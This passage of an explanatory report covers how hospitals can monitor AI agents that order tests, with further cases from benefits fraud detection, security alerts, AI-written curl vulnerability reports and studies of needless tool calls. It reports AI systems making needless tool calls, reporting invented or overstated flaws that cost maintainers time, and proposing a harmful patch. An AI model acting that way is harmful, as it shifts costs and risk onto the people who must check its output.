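Designers of these rules usually prefer strict definitions because loose ones can label appropriate care as overuse, as *Agreement among measures examining low value imaging for low back pain* explains. *Evaluation of Low-Value Diagnostic Testing for 4 Common Conditions* used both strict and loose criteria to get a range, which would also work for an agent. But neither version corrects for uneven coding, which *Low-Value Care at the Actionable Level of Individual Health Systems* warns can bias comparisons between health systems. An agent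 that records more diagnoses than doctors did could appear to order less low-value care, because each extra diagnosis may make a test count as appropriate.

### A control chart for yield

A control chart plots a measure over time and raises an alarm when it moves further from its baseline than chance would usually take it. A common limit is three standard errors. For a yield of p over n orders:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

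Suppose an agent's baseline yield is 12%, and a faulty update lowers it to 8%. The table shows how many orders the hospital needs before it is likely to notice the drop.

| Orders in each window | Standard error | Alarm if yield is below | Chance of an alarm in one window if the true yield is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 points | 2.3% | 1% |
| 300 | 1.9 points | 6.4% | 17% |
| 600 | 1.3 points | 8.0% | 54% |
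| 1,200 | 0.9 points | 9.2% | 94% |

If the true yield falls to 8%, the hospital needs about 600 orders before 8% lies three standard errors below the baseline. Even then, the chance of an alarm is only about even, because the measured yield will be above 8% about half the time. A 90% chance requires about 1,100 orders. An agent that orders 20 scans a day reaches 600 in a month, but one that orders ten a week takes more than a year.

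A tighter limit would detect a rise sooner but cause more false alarms. If a hospital checks 20 measures every month, a limit of two standard errors would give about 11 false alarms a year, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. A limit of three standard errors would give fewer than one a year.

For rare tests, the hospital can use longer windows or pool several kinds of order. Pooling works best if each kind keeps its own baseline, because otherwise a change in the mix of tests can look like a change in yield. In this example, the yield of three tests falls by about a third:

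| Test | Orders | Baseline yield | Expected findings | Actual findings | Standard errors below baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 12% | 24 | 16 | 1.7 |
| B | 150 | 6% | 9 | 6 | 1.0 |
| C | 250 | 20% | 50 | 33 | 2.7 |
| All three | 600 | – | 83 | 55 | 3.4 |

None of the tests would trigger an alarm alone, but the pooled result would. But pooling can hide a problem if one test's yield falls while another's rises, so the hospital should still plot each test separately.

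Missed disease takes longer to monitor because it is rarer. Suppose the baseline is two missed cases per 1,000 untested patients. If the alarm limit is three standard errors above the baseline, a doubled rate would reach it only after about 4,500 patients. With a limit of two standard errors, about 2,000 are enough. The lower limit is worth the extra false alarms here, since a late alarm could mean more patients with untreated disease.

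The baseline should come from a fixed period, such as the first three months after a successful trial. If the hospital compares each month only with the one before, the yield could fall by 0.3 points a month, from 12% to 8% in just over a year, without raising an alarm.

### Finding out whether the agent caused the change

A control chart can show that ordering has changed, but not whether the cause was a bad update to the agent or something else, such as a flu season. Comparing departments that use the agent with similar ones that don't helps to separate these causes. Suppose orders rise from 40 to 46 per 100 patients in departments with the agent, and from 40 to 44 in those without it. If the departments would otherwise have changed in the same way, the agent probably accounts for two of the six extra orders per 100 patients.

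A staggered launch makes that assumption safer. The hospital introduces the agent in one department after another, in random order, and compares departments that have it with those still waiting. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, an October 2025 report by Angus, Khera and colleagues, recommends such designs because most proposed monitoring covers safety and compliance but not whether patients do better. It also notes that other industries routinely run quick randomised tests of their business software, while health systems rarely do.

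The SAMURAI-fracture trial in England is a good model, though its AI gives advice and places no orders. The software marks possible fractures on X-rays for emergency clinicians. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Novak, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) describes how three groups of hospitals and minor injury units switch the software on and off in alternate months for six months. The groups are randomly assigned to start with it on or off. Each site serves as its own comparison, and alternating months reduces the effect of seasonal changes in injuries. The supplier may not change the algorithm during the trial, so an update can't distort the results.

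The main outcome is the share of patients who have an unnecessary healthcare contact because of a wrong diagnosis. This includes patients sent to a fracture clinic without a fracture and patients who have to come back because a clinician missed one. Software that marked everything or marked nothing would do badly on this measure. An ordering agent needs an outcome like this, which gets worse with both overuse and underuse.

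However, a combined outcome can improve even when one of its parts gets worse. If needless clinic visits fell from 4% to 2% of patients while missed fractures rose from 1.5% to 2%, the total would improve from 5.5% to 4%. The trial should report the two parts separately. Its measure of accuracy also has a weakness, because the specialists whose reports serve as the standard can see the AI's marks and may repeat its mistakes.

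Novak and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in unnecessary contacts from 5.5% to 4.0%, and aim to include 45,000 patients. Randomising individual patients would require only about 6,300. Switching the software for whole sites usually requires more, because patients treated at the same site in the same month tend to be similar. Clinicians may also carry habits from a month with AI into the next month without it, so the analysis includes a term for this carryover. The trial began recruiting in January 2026, and the protocol, published in August, contains no results.

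### Withholding borderline orders at random

Switching the whole agent on and off can show whether it helps overall, but not which of its orders to drop. To find that out, a hospital could randomise individual orders near the test threshold. Whenever the agent proposes a test for a patient whose estimated risk is between, say, 0.7% and 1.5%, software would place the order or withhold it at random, with equal probability. The hospital would then compare later tests, return visits and missed disease in the two groups. Because it knows each patient's chance of being tested, it could also use the results to correct for selective labels in that range of risk.

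The ethical case for this is that nobody knows whether borderline orders help. In the worked example, withholding the test from a patient with a 1.5% chance of disease loses only about 0.4 points on average, and a patient with a 0.7% chance is slightly better off without it. But a small average loss can include serious losses for some patients. Among 1,000 untested patients at 1.5%, about 15 would have the disease, and the test would have found 14 of them.

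A fair design would exclude emergencies and any disease for which a short delay is dangerous. Clinicians could override the software. A nurse would call each untested patient within a few days and arrange the test if the symptoms had persisted. Analysts should keep overridden patients in the group the software assigned, because doctors will tend to override it for the sickest patients. An independent panel should be able to stop the study if it finds too many missed cases.

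Hospitals disagree about whether such a study needs research approval. Angus and colleagues explain that some treat the evaluation of an AI tool as quality improvement, which is exempt from research ethics review in the United States. Others regard it as research, because the benefit is uncertain and the results are meant to help future patients. SAMURAI-fracture has ethical approval and includes patients unless they opt out, on the grounds that the AI doesn't change the clinician's final decision. That reasoning wouldn't cover random withholding, which does change a patient's care. Random withholding should have ethics review, and patients should at least know about it and be able to refuse. If a hospital skips the study, its patients are still exposed to orders of uncertain benefit, and it learns much less about whether those orders help.

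### What to do when an alarm sounds

When an alarm goes off, the hospital should lower the agent's authority level the same day. If the agent was placing CT scans itself, it should queue them for approval until someone finds the cause. This won't help if the alarm is about missed disease, because reviewers never see the orders that the agent failed to suggest. In that case, clinicians should go back to choosing the tests themselves.

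Clinicians should then review about 100 recent cases, including some in which the agent ordered nothing, and a similar number from before the change. They shouldn't know which period a case comes from. Meanwhile, the pattern in the records can point to the cause.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Orders jump on one date at every site | A new model or new instructions | Restore the old version and repeat the pre-launch tests |
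| Total orders rise, but orders per comparable patient do not | More patients or sicker ones | Set a new baseline |
| Orders rise at one site after a new contract or bonus | Payment by volume | Remove the incentive and check the agent's settings |
| Differences between groups of patients widen after each retraining | The agent is learning from its own tests | Retrain it with data from randomised orders |
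| Claims rules flag more orders, but chart review finds no change | New billing codes | Repair the rule |

Once the hospital has fixed the cause, it should restore the agent's authority in stages, as it did at launch. If nobody can find a cause, the agent should stay at the lower level of authority.

### Who has to act

US rules don't make clear who must check whether an AI tool still helps patients after launch. According to Angus and colleagues, developers are responsible for the initial evaluation of tools that need FDA review, but that evaluation doesn't always cover effects on patients' health. Many tools need no review, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts administrative software and some software that supports clinical decisions. A supplier might describe an agent that only queues orders as decision support, but it would be hard to describe an agent that places orders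 on its own that way.

Hospitals may want to evaluate their tools but often lack the money or expertise. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, has said he doesn't believe any US health system can validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, is developing a certificate for responsible use of AI with an industry coalition. If a patient sues, the clinician, the hospital or the developer might be liable, but courts have decided few such cases. The European Union has passed a more comprehensive law. This information dates from October 2025, so a hospital should check the current rules before launch.

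Until the law is clearer, the hospital should settle the duties in writing. One named clinician should have the power to lower the agent's authority without asking permission. The contract should require the supplier to announce every model update in advance, keep the previous version available and hand over the order logs. Otherwise, the hospital may see a sudden rise in orders without knowing that the model had just changed.

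## Agents that trigger actions in security, benefits and software

Automated systems outside medicine also trigger actions that take up other people's time or money. They can penalise a benefit claimant, lock an account or report a software flaw for an engineer to investigate. The evidence comes from conventional software in Michigan's benefits office, AI tools that people use to find software flaws, and AI agents in experiments.

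| | Benefits | Security | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Fraud finding with a penalty | Locked account, or a report of a flaw | Web search or running code |
| Proxy | Mismatched records, or no reply to a questionnaire | Alerts raised or flaws claimed | Correct final answers |
| Who bears the false alarms | Claimants | Staff and software maintainers | Whoever pays for the computing |
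| Cascade | Seized wages and tax refunds | Searches for similar flaws | Further calls |
| Remedy | A hearing before any penalty | Reversible responses, limits on reports | A price per call |

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan automated its unemployment agency's fraud checks after the state's Auditor General found that the agency had not collected fraud penalties for over three years. The agency also owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The new system, MiDAS, searched claims for signs of fraud.

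MiDAS sent questionnaires to claimants' online accounts and gave them ten days to answer. Certain answers led to a fraud finding, as did failing to answer in time. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that some questionnaires never went out. Others went to dormant accounts, because the system checked claims from the previous six years.

Each step in the ECG cascade described earlier raised the probability of disease, but silence from a dormant account does not raise the probability of fraud. If 80% of honest claimants and 80% of dishonest ones fail to reply, the likelihood ratio is 1, and by Bayes' rule the odds of fraud do not change.

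The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the agency's own review of findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed:

| Who decided | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

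The higher figure of 93% in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) comes from an earlier check of only some cases. Appeals had settled another 4,955 cases, about one in 14 of all findings. Appeals were a weak safeguard because people can't appeal a finding they haven't heard about.

In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received too much money but had not meant to cheat, so even a real overpayment was a poor sign of fraud. The error rate was much lower in cases involving investigators, but the agency didn't assign those cases at random, and it still reversed 44% of the findings in them.

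The state imposed penalties before any review, and Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that large fines followed automatically. The state also garnished wages and took tax refunds, and it later dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR (2017). After the review, the agency began refunding $20.8 million.

Claimants sued in 2015, and a court gave final approval to a separate $20 million settlement in January 2024, as the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) records. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) says computer errors led to false accusations against about 40,000 people. Only those who had to pay or lost a tax refund without a chance to defend themselves were eligible. A better system would flag the overpayment and hold any penalty until an official had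 heard from the claimant and found evidence of intent.

### Why most security alerts are false

Intrusion detection software watches a network for signs of attack. Attacks make up a far smaller share of network events than disease does of most patient groups, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a company logs a million events a day, 20 of which belong to an attack, and its detector flags 90% of those. The share of alerts that are real then depends almost entirely on how often the detector flags harmless events:

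| Harmless events flagged | Real alerts per day | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 0.001% | 18 | 10 | 64% |

A detector that caught every attack event would add only two real alerts a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, staff would need 85 hours a day to spend five minutes on each alert. The company therefore has a strong reason to let an agent respond by itself.

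At that rate, the agent would act on about 56 false alerts for each real one, so whether it should respond depends on what the response costs. If it locks an account and the owner loses $20 worth of work, false alarms cost the company about $1,100 for each attack event it stops, which may be worth paying. If it wipes and rebuilds a server for $5,000, they cost about $280,000. An agent could reasonably lock an account on a single alert but would need much stronger evidence before wiping a server.

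A further check helps if it makes different mistakes from the detector. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real alerts and only 5% of the false ones. About 16 real and 50 false alerts remain, so 24% are real. But if the detector flags logins from new countries and the further check flags new laptops, an employee who travels with a new laptop will set off both, and the agent will have less evidence than it seems.

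### AI-written reports of software flaws

Reporting a security flaw is also a kind of order, because somebody has to investigate the report. The curl project, whose file-transfer software runs on billions of devices, used to pay for valid reports. Someone could submit many doubtful reports, get paid if any proved valid, and lose almost nothing on the rest. During 2025, people sent curl a large number of AI-written reports, many describing flaws that didn't exist.

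Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, asked reporters to declare their use of AI, banned some of them and shamed others in public. None of this stopped the reports, according to LWN, and the project ended the payments at the start of February 2026.

The reports then became more accurate and more numerous. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that invented flaws were no longer a problem by April, and that 15–16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the surge in AI-generated reports. Better AI models probably explain the change in quality, so it is weak evidence about the effect of ending the payments.

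By May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. If a similar share were confirmed, curl would have had four to five times as many real vulnerabilities to fix and four to five times as many other reports to reject. A chart of yield alone would not have shown that the maintainers were being overwhelmed. In October they received about ten reports a day for several days, as Stenberg notes in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

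A vulnerability report takes hours to days to assess, according to Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The talk cites an example from Contrast Security, a security vendor, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. When someone runs such a scan on software they don't maintain, the review cost falls on its maintainers.

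In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that curl had asked to join, reported 45 vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner had therefore found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases but overstated most of them, partly because curl raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. The completely wrong report proposed a patch that would have created the weakness it warned about. If an agent had been allowed to apply patches itself, this false alarm could have done damage.

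Yet discarding AI-written reports would have left flaws in curl. The same service had already found one of the worst in a long time. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file to it (Stenberg, *A UAF turned RCE*, 2026). An Anthropic researcher reported the flaw in September, and the maintainers confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Engineers at another company, Aisle, used AI tools to find 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person (Stenberg, *A curl audit by Aisle*, 2026).

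Reports can also lead to further reports. When curl publishes a fix, people feed it to AI models to search for similar mistakes, as Stenberg says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). Suppose 15% of reports lead to a published fix and each fix prompts seven new reports. Each report then leads to 1.05 more on average, so each round would bring more reports than the last until the searchers ran out of flaws.

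Curl has responded by sorting vulnerability reports by severity. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities publicly, where anyone can help assess them, and serious ones privately. Stenberg accepts that this will give attackers slightly more time to exploit the minor ones. Each report takes as much work as before, but more people can share it. The project also limits each contributor to two open code changes at a time, which is similar to capping the number of orders an agent can place.

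### Needless tool calls

AI agents often call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, when they could answer without them. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) measured this with school mathematics problems. Each of 16 models first attempted every problem eight times without tools. A problem counted as simple for a model that got it right at least half the time. The researchers then offered the models a tool for running code and counted how often they called it.

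The models averaged 0.93 tool calls per simple problem and only slightly more on hard ones. GPT-5.2 made 0.10 calls per simple problem, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained to use tools made 3.09. Access to the tool also lowered average accuracy on simple problems by 3 to 14 percentage points, depending on the type of model. Some of that drop may not be real. The researchers picked the simple problems using the same attempts that gave the score without tools, so lucky attempts would have raised that score.

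Training that rewarded only correct answers made the overuse worse. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8. Zeng and colleagues then continued training with a deduction of 0.05 per call from the reward for a correct answer. Since a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, a call was worth making only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by up to about 2.5 percentage points. These are the results on school problems (GSM8K) and two years of a much harder competition (AIME), with the average number of rounds of calls in brackets:

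| Model and test | Correct answers only | With a price per call |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 92.3% (2.2) | 92.4% (0.3) |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0% (4.5) | 35.8% (2.3) |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% (8.6) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32B, GSM8K | 94.1% (0.5) | 94.9% (0.1) |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 56.9% (3.2) | 59.2% (1.5) |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 54.7% (4.1) | 53.3% (1.7) |

Penalizing calls reduced them by 67% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one, with little change in average accuracy. The largest drop in accuracy, 4.2 points on AIME 2024, is about one problem out of 30, so it could be noise.

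Telling an agent to use fewer tools is a cruder method. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that such instructions also removed calls the models needed. One small model lost 17 points of accuracy on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call saved per question. The clinical agents trained by Murphy and Saenz similarly asked too little about the sickest patients.

One solution is to penalize extra tool calls less on hard questions. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, had a model attempt each question 16 times, at least twice without tools. The penalty for extra calls grew with the share of attempts that succeeded. For example, a correct answer that would lose 40% of its reward under the full penalty loses 35% if 14 attempts succeed, but 5% if only two do. Compared with ordinary training, this method cut calls by 18–25% and raised average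 scores by 7–10%, although another change to the training may account for some of the gain.

The training experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, on questions with known answers. A hospital can't use the same method to measure a case's difficulty if nobody knows the right decision. Unlike a needless calculation, a needless call that sends an email or deletes a file might cause harm.

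### How far the comparison with medicine goes

The arithmetic of rare targets applies directly to security. Unlike diseases, attackers can deliberately set off false alarms to lock staff out, and they can change their methods once they learn what triggers a detector. A security agent's threshold can therefore go out of date much faster than a medical one.

Harm is also easy to overlook when other people bear it. Michigan's claimants lost wages and curl's maintainers lost time, while the people who triggered the actions lost little. Needless tool calls are easier to fix because whoever runs the agent usually pays for them and so has a reason to put a price on each one.

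A true finding can help many more people in software than in medicine, where a scan that finds a cancer helps one patient. Fixing one flaw in curl protects everyone who installs the update. This justifies accepting a lower yield from a search for software flaws than from most medical tests, provided the maintainers have time to read the results.

Overdiagnosis has only a loose counterpart in software. Many of the bugs that AI finds in curl are real but have never troubled a user, much like a slow cancer that would never cause symptoms. But an engineer can often work out what would trigger a bug, while no doctor can tell which patient is overdiagnosed. Fixing a confirmed bug is also usually quick, whereas treating a cancer may require surgery. The fix may prevent later trouble too, because, as a HAProxy developer pointed out in a comment on Stenberg's April post, a new feature could make a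 harmless old bug dangerous.

Many software actions are easy to undo, which supports giving an agent more freedom to take them. An administrator can unlock an account in minutes, whereas unnecessary surgery can't be reversed. But a mistake that can be reversed quickly may still stand for a long time. Michigan could cancel a fraud finding with a few keystrokes, yet many claimants waited two years or more for it to do so. Before letting an agent act alone, an organisation should check how quickly it can reverse a mistake and whether the person affected would know to ask.
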